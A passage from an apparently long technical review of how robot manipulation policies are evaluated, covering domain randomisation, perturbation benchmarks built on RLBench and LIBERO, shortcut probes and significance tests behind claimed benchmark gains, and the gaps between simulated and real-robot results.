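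Wide randomisation ranges can also make a policy too cautious. A gripper that has to hold the greasiest mug will squeeze hard, and may crush a paper cup. He and Xu note that training for the worst cases helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. Mozifian and colleagues warn that varying a relevant setting too much, or varying irrelevant ones, can worsen results on the real robot. A random change can even make the task impossible, so Jin and colleagues kept the table height and clutter fixed during each episode.

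Drawing each setting independently is simple, but real properties are often correlated. A wet counter, for example, is both shiny and slippery. If the program draws shine and friction separately, the policy can't use shine to predict how far a mug will slide. By the argument of Rabinovitz and colleagues, training will then favour ignoring shine, even though it would be a useful warning in a real kitchen.

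Drawing each setting independently also rarely produces harmful combinations like the tall box and low camera described earlier. If a grasp fails only when four settings each fall in a particular tenth of their range, a set of 1,000 simulated demonstrations has about a 10% chance of including that case.

Domain randomisation misses effects that the simulator has no setting for. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, gear play, wear and fluid flow among the things that simulators left out. Varying the friction of a rigid object, for example, does not make it bend. Similarly, in the sponge-wiping test described earlier, a support that moved in reality was fixed in all 30 simulated layouts.

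Cloth is a particularly difficult case. He and Xu describe a 2018 policy trained with random appearance and physics that succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real cloth task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. They conclude that stronger randomisation has narrowed the gap for soft materials less than other approaches, such as teaching the robot a different kind of action. They also expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, but nobody has run a controlled comparison.

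As with the drawer earlier, randomising settings never changes the structure of the task. In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot always has to pick up a hammer and hit a block. With all five settings randomised, the policy Jin and colleagues trained succeeded at this task in 11.5% of real trials, compared with 63.1% for stacking two bowls. It failed all 60 attempts in cluttered scenes, even when its training scenes had contained clutter.

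RoboTwin 2.0's demonstrations come from programs, so, like RLBench's, they do not show how to recover from a mistake. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that trained on clean RoboTwin 2.0 scenes and ran in randomised ones. In one failure, the left arm put a mug down beside a rack, but the right arm never lifted it onto the rack, and the episode ran out of time. Training with varied textures and lighting would not have shown the policy what to do next. In tests by Chen and colleagues, π0 hung the mug in 11% of episodes in clean scenes and 3% in randomised ones, so most of the difficulty was present without randomisation.

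## How far do success rates fall when the scene changes?

A perturbation test measures how well a trained policy performs in unfamiliar conditions. The tester records its success rate in ordinary scenes, changes a feature such as the colour of the mug or the position of the camera, and runs the same policy again without further training. Papers report the drop either in percentage points or as a share of the original success rate, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a drop of 10 percentage points or 25%.

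As with domain randomisation, the scene change must not alter the task. Pumacay and colleagues write this condition as p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train) and p(y | x_test) = p(y | x_train). The observations x differ from those in training, but the correct action y for each observation stays the same.

Changing one feature at a time also helps to find the cause of a failure. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboView-Bias* that domain randomisation makes this difficult because it varies many settings at once.

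### Fourteen changes to RLBench

THE COLOSSEUM applies this method to 20 of RLBench's 100 tasks. Pumacay and colleagues kept only tasks whose waypoints would still work after the changes, so that the planner could still produce demonstrations. This excludes tasks in which a change would require a new plan. The chosen tasks vary in action and length, from opening a drawer in under 100 steps to emptying a dishwasher in more than 1,000.

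| What changes | Features | Examples of the range |
|---|---|---|
| The object the robot handles | Colour, texture, size | 20 colours, 213 textures; a basketball from 75% to 125% of its normal size |
| The object that receives it, such as a rack | Colour, texture, size | The same colours and textures |
| Surroundings | Light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, extra objects, camera pose | 78 extra objects; cameras move by up to about 10 centimetres |
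| Physics | Friction, mass | Friction from 0.75 to 1.0 |

Some changes do not fit some tasks. Opening a drawer involves no receiving object, for example, and the simulator cannot resize the dishwasher.

Pumacay and colleagues compared five methods. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP use 2D camera images and a vision network pretrained on everyday pictures. PerAct and RVT build a 3D representation of the scene from images with depth. These four learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes. VoxPoser needs no robot training, because a language model writes code that maps where the gripper should go. Each test used a single RLBench variation of the task, but object positions still varied.

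Changing one feature of the scene reduced success by 30% to 50%, and making all the changes together reduced it by at least 75%. Adding objects and changing the colour of the handled object or the light reduced success most overall. Moving the cameras greatly reduced the success of the two image-based policies, but not of PerAct or RVT, which convert the images into a 3D form before choosing an action. Extra objects hurt PerAct and RVT but had little effect on MVP-MLP, possibly because its vision network had been trained on cluttered real images. VoxPoser's success also changed little, falling by only about 3% on the task of sliding a block to a target, but it did well on only two tasks.

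With 25 episodes per test, the margin of error for one task can reach 20 percentage points. The margin for an average over 20 tasks is about four points, so the large overall losses are not sampling noise. But Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences between policies are less certain.

Pumacay and colleagues also tested whether training on changed scenes would help. PerAct's success rate was about 34.5% in unchanged scenes and 6.4% with every change applied. A new copy, trained on 100 demonstrations per task with all the changes present, reached about 27.5%, a gain of 21.1 points. This recovered three-quarters of the loss, so most of the original drop came from PerAct not having trained on such changes. They emphasise the remaining gap and conclude that the changes make the tasks harder in themselves.

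### The real-robot check

The real-robot check compared a copy of PerAct trained and tested in simulation with another trained and tested on a real arm, and gave an overall R² of 0.614. The four tasks were inserting a part onto a square peg, sliding a block, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces. Pumacay and colleagues 3D-printed the real objects to match the simulated ones, and in unchanged scenes the two copies' success rates differed by only 6.7 percentage points.

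Agreement (R²) ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 for seven features, including table colour (the highest), light colour and extra objects, but only from 0.46 to 0.52 for the handled object's colour, table texture and camera pose. Each value is based on about 12 points, from three runs of four tasks, so the ranking of features is uncertain. On the real robot, recolouring the handled object cut success by 82.6%, while resizing it slightly improved success.

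### Changing LIBERO

More recent tests use VLAs, and many modify LIBERO. In LIBERO's standard test, the instructions, objects and furniture are the same as in training, and only the starting positions differ slightly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect at a time and ran three VLAs for 50 episodes per task. The table gives each policy's average success rate over the 40 tasks, calculated from the published per-task results.

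| Test condition | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| New colour, texture or size of object | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| New surroundings | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Objects moved | 0% | Below 1% | 21% |
| New goal made from familiar objects and actions | 0% | 0% | 1% |

When objects were moved, π0.5 had an average success rate of 21%, but it failed every episode on 25 of the 40 tasks and succeeded at least 88% of the time on seven others. In a separate test, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once objects had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 handled moves of up to 0.4.

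*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Several of the ten are versions of the same policy, so the averages below do not represent VLAs in general.

| Change | Average success | Lowest policy | Highest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.5% | 97.6% |
| Background textures | 67.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Wording | 65.3% | 26.8% | 83.6% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 4.4% | 91.6% |
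| Extra or moved objects | 60.9% | 31.6% | 77.1% |
| Image noise | 50.8% | 12.2% | 79.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 0.3% | 66.4% |

The camera could move to twice its normal distance or swing widely around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call these changes modest. A second camera on the wrist helped greatly because only the fixed camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera, compared with 16.8% without it.

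LIBERO-Plus also tests the assumption, discussed earlier, that each change affects success separately. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the assumption held, s₁₁/s₀₀ would equal (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀). The measure that Fei and colleagues use simplifies to

Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²,

which is zero in that case and negative when the combination is worse. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each single change and each pair, and found consistently negative values. One-at-a-time tests therefore underestimate the damage when several things differ at once, as they usually do in a new kitchen.

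In *LIBERO-X* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues add changes in five cumulative levels. They first trained five VLAs on 2,520 new human demonstrations, covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, to make the training data more varied than LIBERO's.

| Level | What it adds | Average of five VLAs | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6% | 53.2% |
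| 3 | Swapped and extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and unseen objects | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% |

Rearranging the objects caused the biggest loss in points. Rewording took off another 3.3 points, which Wang and colleagues describe as modest, but this cut the remaining success rate by 28%. Some failures were also due to a strict time limit of 1.1 times the average human time, since success rates kept rising until the limit was raised to about 1.3 times that average.

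### Policies trained on real robots

The LIBERO policies were all trained on demonstrations from the simulator. Two other suites use realistic simulated scenes to test VLAs trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, ran three such policies on 10 tasks with 15 kinds of change, using 25 episodes for each combination. They score progress from 0 to 1, so a robot that grasps and lifts an object but doesn't deliver it gets partial credit. To rank the changes, they calculate

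RMSD = √(mean of (r_changed − r_default)²),

where r is a policy's average progress on one task and the mean covers all policies and tasks. Unseen objects had the largest effect, followed by moved objects, extra objects, and instructions that need outside knowledge. Lighting and blur had the smallest effects.

Because the formula squares each difference, the RMSD doesn't show whether a change helped or hurt. Moving the camera sometimes improved progress, which raises the RMSD as much as an equal loss would. Chance raises it too. If scores within a task have a standard deviation of 0.35, two averages of 25 episodes will typically differ by about 0.10 even when the change has no effect. The purely visual changes all had RMSDs of at least 0.12, so the weakest effects may be little more than noise. The result for moved objects is clearer, since average progress fell by 0.12 for both π0 and its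 variant π0-FAST.

In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes across 120 pick-and-place tasks. Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions in two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded 90% to 100% of the time under different lighting and at least 85% with new backgrounds and table textures. It succeeded 95% of the time when objects were up to 20 centimetres from their usual places, but 62.5% when they were up to 30 centimetres away. Its success rate was 85% when the external camera moved but only 60% when the wrist camera did.

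### Which changes matter most

Success usually falls more when a scene change requires a different movement, or alters how the image relates to the movement, than when it changes surface appearance. Moved objects, unseen objects and moved cameras were among the changes that lowered success most in several suites. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the same for object positions in *Colosseum V2*, the successor to THE COLOSSEUM. On two-armed tasks, randomising object positions lowered success by an average of 40.9% for ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, and 51.4% for π0.5.

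Changes in appearance hurt some policies more than others. Colour changes were a major problem for PerAct and RVT, which had no pretraining on real images. In Colosseum V2, visual changes lowered success by an average of about 29% for ACT but only 8% to 10% for π0.5. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its larger, pretrained vision network.

Liu and colleagues tested π0 and several systems built around vision-language models on a single grasping task. π0's success rate averaged 53.9% over 141 object colours and 30.2% over 21 camera poses. Across the systems, the effect of colour depended strongly on the viewpoint, while the effect of viewpoint depended less on colour.

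The order of difficulty can change with new training methods. In 2025, changing the arm's starting pose was one of the two changes in LIBERO-Plus that lowered success rates most. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 96.2% success under that change, close to its 98.2% in the original scenes, and 87.8% over all seven types of change. Changes in camera viewpoint and large rearrangements remained difficult.

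### Do policies ignore the instruction?

A policy that follows instructions should be unaffected by rewording but change its behaviour when the goal changes. Testing only one can mislead. The VLAs in LIBERO-PRO looked robust when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions, but they failed almost every episode with a new goal. In one example, the robot made the same movement when the instruction was replaced with a meaningless string of letters.

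Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT. With a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks but dropped substantially on the longer tasks. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the scene, the robot still tended to go for the original one. In Colosseum V2, ACT's success rate barely fell when Morgan and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task.

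Other policies do use language, but they don't reliably respond the same way to two sentences with the same meaning. In the two-armed tasks of Colosseum V2, π0.5 lost 63.6% of its success with a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction and 91.2% with random words. On RoboLab, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when the instructions were vague.

Training scenes probably explain much of the difference. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can learn the correct movement from the image alone. Wang and colleagues count an average of 2.6 tasks per scene in LIBERO and six in their own training set, so the instruction is more useful to a policy trained on their set.

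### Weak policies or a weak benchmark?

A drop in success rate outside the training range does not by itself show that a benchmark is faulty. An RLBench score measures performance on RLBench's scenes, and THE COLOSSEUM is designed to test policies on changes that were absent from training. A policy that has seen only one camera position has had little chance to learn how moving the camera alters the image. Similarly, *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* found that OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was in one of the two positions it had seen in training.

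The training experiments support this defence. PerAct partially recovered, and Fei and colleagues improved a version of OpenVLA-OFT by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. In LIBERO-X, π0.5's success rate still fell by more than two-thirds between the first and last levels, despite more varied training data.

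Wang and colleagues argue that variety of movement matters more than the amount of data. On their easiest test level, OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% after training on their data and 0.9% after training on the LIBERO-Plus data, which reuse LIBERO's recorded movements. However, this comparison favours their data because they built the test scenes from their training scenes.

Even if the policies are to blame for the drops, a benchmark should show which policies are better. Standard LIBERO often fails to do this. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with a wrist camera and 95.3% without one, a small gap that widens when the fixed camera moves. OpenVLA and π0.5 had the same average in the standard LIBERO-PRO test, but only π0.5 could handle any of the moved objects. The benchmark is more at fault when a policy fails on changes within its training range, because the standard score then overstates even what the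 policy has learned.

The size of a drop depends on the test as well as the policy. π0 scored below 1% with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO but 70.4% in the layout tests of LIBERO-Plus, which mix moved objects with extra ones and use different distances. A low starting score can also hide the effect of a scene change, since the score of a policy that nearly always fails can't fall much further. For this reason, Sedlacek and colleagues left GR00T N1.5, the weakest of their three policies, out of their discussion of individual changes, and Morgan and colleagues averaged only over tasks with at least 10% success in unchanged scenes.

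A high score in a benchmark's usual scenes is poor evidence of success in different ones, especially for policies trained on narrow data. The published drops in success rate do not predict how often a robot would fail in a particular kitchen, because the benchmark designers chose which features to change and by how much. To estimate that failure rate, a tester would need to know how often real kitchens differ in each of these features.

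Passing a perturbation test would not show that a policy can do new tasks. On RoboLab, π0.5 rarely failed the two banana tasks when the lighting changed, yet it failed 72% of episodes across all 120 tasks. Like domain randomisation, THE COLOSSEUM varies a task's settings but not its structure, because it keeps only tasks whose waypoints remain valid after the changes.

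## Can a policy score highly without the skill the benchmark names?

LIBERO gives instructions as ordinary sentences, so a high score seems to show that a policy understands language. Many readers also take it to show that the policy generalises broadly and needed a large pretrained network to do so. In their June 2026 audit, Jiang and colleagues tested whether scores justify such conclusions on the five suites that recent papers report most often: LIBERO, CALVIN, RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 and SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO.

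A high score is strong evidence of a skill only if policies without the skill rarely reach it. In terms of odds,

odds of skill after a high score = odds before × P(high score | skill) / P(high score | no skill).

Suppose 90% of policies that understand instructions score above some threshold. If only 5% of the others do, a high score multiplies the odds that a policy understands instructions by 18. If 80% of the others do, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence of understanding. Jiang and colleagues compare the second case to a written driving test with a published answer key, which people can pass by memorising the key, although many who pass can also drive.

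### A task number in place of the instruction

Jiang and colleagues looked for such a shortcut by building a deliberately simple policy, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, and consists of a pretrained vision network and a small network that outputs movements. It has no language encoder and was not pretrained on large robot datasets.

LIBERO and CALVIN both use a fixed, public list of tasks, so the probe can use a number for each task instead of a sentence. Each number has its own list of values, which start out random and change during training. At test time, the program looks up the values for the current task and passes them to the probe along with the camera images. The probe learns that number 17, for example, goes with a certain set of movements, but the number itself has no meaning. On CALVIN, where the test uses new wordings,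 the probe also doesn't have to match an unfamiliar sentence to a familiar task.

| Test | Probe | Widely used VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN D→D (ATC) | 3.12 | 2.83 | 4.52 |
| CALVIN ABC→D (ATC) | 3.24 | 2.48 | 4.78 |
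| CALVIN ABCD→D (ATC) | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.80 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | 60.4% | 72.8% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4% | 72.8% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv (WidowX arm) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The probe came within one percentage point of the best result on three of LIBERO's four suites. On CALVIN, it did about as well as some widely used policies but fell well short of the best. It trailed far behind on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa. The training data for SimplerEnv have no short list of instructions to number, so Jiang and colleagues gave the probe a text encoder there, but it never succeeded.

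The probe's reported LIBERO scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training and reported whichever did best on the test itself. The selected versions averaged 97.6% across the four suites, compared with 95.1% for the final versions. LIBERO has no separate set of episodes for choosing between versions, so other researchers can gain a few points in the same way.

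Later work found that a high score on LIBERO requires even less. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) shrank a task-number policy until its success rate fell sharply. With 540,000 parameters and no pretraining, it averaged 95.1% over 2,000 episodes, while a version of π0.5 about 7,700 times larger had a reported average of 97.5%. Success fell to 88.6% at 240,000 parameters and 68.3% at 90,000, with the long tasks failing first. In the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus, these small policies succeeded only 46% to 56% of the time, and they almost never succeeded when the lighting or colour changed.

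### Which tests need the instruction?

Sendai and colleagues also shuffled the numbers so that each one referred to the wrong task. This change alone reduced the success rate of a one-million-parameter version from 96.75% to about chance. The policy was therefore using its number to choose among tasks it had memorised. A larger policy can use a sentence in the same way, and then it only needs to tell 40 sentences apart, without any wider understanding of language.

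Policies can score highly on some suites without using the instructions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a 49-million-parameter policy with and without instructions. On LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, removing the instructions cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%, close to the 10% expected from choosing a task at random. On the other three LIBERO suites, the loss was at most 11.2 points, because the scene usually shows which task is required. In LIBERO Object, for example, each target has its own set of surrounding objects, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out.

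A policy can complete a benchmark task without following the instruction it is given. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) tested this by instructing a policy to do a different task from the scene's usual one. On LIBERO's long tasks, the policy still completed the usual task about 83% of the time.

RoboTwin 2.0 has the same weakness, even though the probe scored poorly on it. Chen and colleagues' policy, trained on the same number of demonstrations as the probe, reached 75.8% in clean scenes and 73.4% in randomised ones. Without instructions, it did slightly better, at 78.5% and 76.1%. A small classifier attached to the policy could identify the task from the first image more than 99.9% of the time. A policy still needs to make difficult two-handed movements to score well on RoboTwin 2.0, but a high score is almost no evidence that it can follow instructions.

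In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced the success of all four policies tested, on both LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0. This is compatible with the earlier finding. Training without language tests whether a suite requires the instruction, while changing the sentence given to an already trained policy tests whether that policy responds to it. A policy may do worse when given a strange sentence even if it never needed the instruction.

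A benchmark can prevent this shortcut by making several goals possible in every scene. *MESA* (2026) varies the objects and their placement widely between episodes. When π0.5 received randomly chosen instructions, its success rate dropped sharply, and the remaining successes came when it happened to attempt the right task.

### Is a one-point gain real?

A new record on a benchmark may be due to luck, even if the benchmark measures the right skill. Jiang and colleagues compared each claimed record with the previous best result quoted in the same paper, and asked whether the published averages were enough to prove an improvement.

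The most sensitive comparison is a paired one, in which policies A and B attempt the same episodes. Episodes that both pass or both fail do not help to separate them. Only disagreements count. For a success-or-failure test with S episodes per task, the audit's test statistic is

Z = G / √( S/(S − 1) × Σₜ (sₜ − dₜ²/S) ).

Here sₜ is the number of episodes of task t on which the policies disagree, dₜ is the number that only B passes minus the number that only A passes, and G is B's total lead, the sum of dₜ over all tasks. The lead is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. More disagreements make the denominator larger, so the same lead is less convincing.

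Suppose policy A passes 490 of the 500 episodes (98%) in a LIBERO suite of ten tasks with 50 episodes each, and policy B passes 495 (99%), so G is 5. The averages don't show how often one policy passed an episode that the other failed. The table shows four possibilities, with B's lead spread over five tasks. The last column treats each such disagreement as a coin toss and gives the exact probability of a split at least this favourable to B if the policies were equally good.

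| Episodes only B passed | Episodes only A passed | Z | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 3% |
| 7 | 2 | 1.66 | 9% |
| 8 | 3 | 1.50 | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.28 | 15% |

All four rows have the same headline scores, 98% against 99%. B's lead is significant only in the top two rows by the audit's test, and only in the top row by the exact calculation. The results differ because Z relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few disagreements. If the two policies had attempted separate random episodes, Z would be about 1.30, and the lead would not be significant.

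Jiang and colleagues derived two limits that can be calculated from the averages alone. In this example, a lead of one or two episodes can never pass their test, whatever the individual episode results, while a lead of seven or more always passes. Policy B would need 99.4% for its average alone to show that it beat A. A lead of three to six episodes remains undecided until someone publishes the result of each episode.

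By this standard, the averages were enough to prove the claimed gain in 19.8% of comparisons on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other claims may still be true, since many fall in the undecided range. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the higher shares purely as a sign of better design. Fewer papers had reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so the scores were further apart and the gains easier to prove.

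That advantage is likely to shrink as scores approach the maximum. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its best policy should succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. LIBERO was saturated within 12 months of its release, and the randomised tasks of RoboTwin 2.0 were saturated after 16. In November 2026, the language-model agent in *SOLVE* (2026) succeeded in 94.6% of RoboTwin 2.0's clean episodes, while the best entry on the public leaderboard had 95.3%, a difference of three or four episodes over the agent's 500.

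A significant difference between two trained policies may not reflect a difference between the methods used to train them. Sendai and colleagues trained the same small policy three times, changing only the random starting point, and its LIBERO average ranged from 94.6% to 96.75%. In a single run, a simple method of predicting movements scored 1.7 points lower than a more elaborate one, but over three runs it scored 0.3 points higher. Many papers train each policy only once, and many of their claimed improvements are about this size.

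Hardware also adds a little noise to the results. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy on ten LIBERO tasks, with the same starting scenes, on two computers that differed only in their CPU. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and in five of them the differences spread to the images and the robot's actions, so two runs of the same episode can end differently.

Publishing the result of every episode would settle many of the undecided cases without further testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, fewer trials than with two independent sets, although the number depends on how often the policies disagree. Scoring partial progress also helps. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* does this and can stop a test as soon as the evidence is sufficient. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test.

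### New draws and new positions

A policy can also be fitted too closely to a benchmark's test, even if nobody trains on the test episodes. Researchers try many designs and settings and publish those that score best, and other groups build on the results. Over several years, this favours policies that suit the particular test.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a policy may be fitted to the exact episodes in the official test, or to the narrow range of situations those episodes come from. They checked for the first by drawing new episodes with the benchmark's own generator, and for the second by widening the range, but only to situations the training data already covered. A drop in score on the second check therefore can't be attributed to unfamiliar scenes, as a drop on LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus can.

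In the official CALVIN test, the blocks always start in the same poses. Jiang and colleagues let them start anywhere in the training range and changed nothing else. The table gives each policy's ATC.

| Policy | Official test | Newly drawn chains | Varied block poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

X-VLA performed about as well on new instruction chains as on the official ones, but new block poses reduced the average number of instructions it completed per chain by more than one. It completed all five instructions in 70.9% of the official chains but only 45.9% of the chains with varied poses.

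Let g(x) be a policy's score when the blocks start in arrangement x, and let x₀ be the official arrangement. The official test estimates g(x₀). Drawing new chains from the official generator changes the order of the instructions but leaves the blocks at x₀, so it also estimates g(x₀). Varying the poses estimates the average of g(x) over the whole training range. If g is unusually high at x₀, this average will be lower than g(x₀), and drawing more chains will not reveal the gap.

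Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from LIBERO's generator and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. The scores, all above 97%, changed by at most 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the policies had not memorised the official starting positions, but not that they can handle positions outside the generator's small range.

The CALVIN result may also have occurred because the official arrangement is easier than most. A block near the edge of the desk or close to the drawer could be harder for any policy to grasp, however its developers had tuned it. A general rise in difficulty might also explain why the three policies lost similar shares of their scores (25%, 23% and 21%). Under either explanation, the official score overstates how well these policies handle the range of positions in their own training data.

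The evidence from SimplerEnv is more specific, because different policies failed in different ways. One task is to stack a green block on a yellow one, always from the same 24 starting states. Jiang and colleagues reversed the colours in the instruction, raised the blocks on supports, or varied the positions of the blocks and the arm, and ran 288 episodes for each policy under each change. All these situations occur about as often as the official ones in BridgeData V2, the usual training data, which was recorded on a real WidowX arm.

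Raising the blocks cut the success rates of two strong policies, X-VLA from 59.7% to 31.3% and Dexbotic from 44.8% to 27.4%. Neither rate changed reliably when the colours in the instruction were reversed. Two weaker policies showed the opposite pattern. CogACT, for example, fell from 20.8% to 9.7% with the reversed instruction but did as well as before with raised blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger policies had learned to act as if every block sits on the table, since a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge. Six of the 12 drops they measured were clearly larger than chance would explain, but their method may understate the uncertainty because it treats repeated trials from the same 24 starting states as independent.

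### Training next to the test

SimplerEnv is meant to be hard partly because policies learn from recordings of a real robot and then have to act in a simulator. But its rules do not restrict the training data, so an entrant can avoid the gap between the two, and a high score does not prove that a policy can cross it.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately built policies that score highly without the skill the benchmark names. They trained a small policy, with 22 million parameters, for each of the four WidowX tasks. Each policy learned from 120 scripted demonstrations in the same simulator, five around each of the 24 official starting states, with objects shifted by at most 2.5 millimetres and turned by at most 15 degrees. Together the four policies passed 91 of the 96 official episodes (94.8%). X-VLA, a vision-language-action model with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, had passed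 92 (95.8%).

The probe had scored zero on the same four tasks after training on the real recordings. It is larger than these four policies and similar in design, so the position of the training data probably explains most of the difference. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the demonstration script until the policies did well, and they present the result only as proof that such a score is possible. The result does not show that X-VLA reached its score the same way, but it does mean that a reader who sees only "95%" cannot know whether the policy learned to transfer from real images to simulated ones.

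This check matters little for the other four suites, whose training data already cover the test or come close to it. For SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues propose either restricting the training data or requiring entrants to state how close their data are to the test.

### How far the audit reaches

The audit cannot show that high-scoring policies lack the skills in question, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because a capable policy would also score highly on LIBERO. Gao and colleagues note the same limit in their survey and ask for separate tests of each claimed ability.

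The audit's overfitting results cover only a few policies, three each on LIBERO and CALVIN and four on one SimplerEnv task. Rerunning a policy requires both its trained weights and the script that produced its published score, and most developers do not release both. Jiang and colleagues report no overfitting results for RoboCasa or RoboTwin 2.0, which do better in the audit largely because of the shortcut and significance checks. The later finding that policies do not need instructions on RoboTwin 2.0 weakens its shortcut result.

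Jiang and colleagues also took the simulators' physics as given. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error, in which a policy had the skill but was marked as failing. They examined 44 failures of the LingBot-VA policy in five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks that involve stacking bowls or putting objects into baskets. In 40 of them, the physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap between two objects and thrown one away at high speed. One can left its basket at 22 metres per second without the robot touching it. After they corrected a threshold in the engine, the policy passed 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. Errors like this can also change the ranking of policies whose true scores are close.

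Jiang and colleagues still recommend the suites for debugging, quick experiments and comparisons with a group's own earlier versions, where the training data and the test stay the same. Their criticism concerns published claims of progress. For new benchmarks, they advise varying objects and scenes more widely, stating the minimum gain that counts as an improvement, and publishing each episode's result.

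*SO-101 Bench*, released four months later, cites the audit and adopts several such safeguards. It keeps 37 of its test objects private and uses a separate set of 39 episodes to choose between saved versions of a policy. All learned policies train on the same demonstrations and with equal computing. The two best learned policies scored 61.4% and 60.8% on 916 episodes, with 95% intervals of about ±3 points, and the benchmark's developer reports them as tied.

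## Do results in simulation predict results on real robots?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from policies trained and tested in the same simulator. Paired tests run policies both in simulation and on a physical arm and compare the results. Most recent paired tests are real-to-sim evaluations, but THE COLOSSEUM trained a separate copy of the policy for each setting in its real-robot check.

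In these paired tests, simulators usually rank clearly better policies above clearly worse ones on short tasks with rigid objects. They are much less reliable for ranking policies that perform similarly, for tasks that need precise contact, and for predicting exact success rates.

### The visual, control and physics gaps

The visual gap is the difference between simulated and real images. Li and colleagues (2024), who built the SIMPLER test suite, measured its effect on Octo-Base, a policy trained on recordings from many kinds of real robot. In a simulated test of picking up a drinks can, Octo-Base never succeeded when the robot arm had its original simulated colours. With one recoloured version of the arm, matched to video of the real robot, it succeeded 29.3% of the time, the same rate as on the real robot. The can, the table and the required movement were the same in both tests.

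The control gap is the difference between how the simulated arm and the real arm respond to the same command. Li and colleagues took the commands recorded while a real Google robot picked up a can and replayed them in the simulator. With the real controller's stiffness and damping settings, the simulated gripper drifted off the recorded path and missed the can. With settings fitted to the recordings, it picked up the can.

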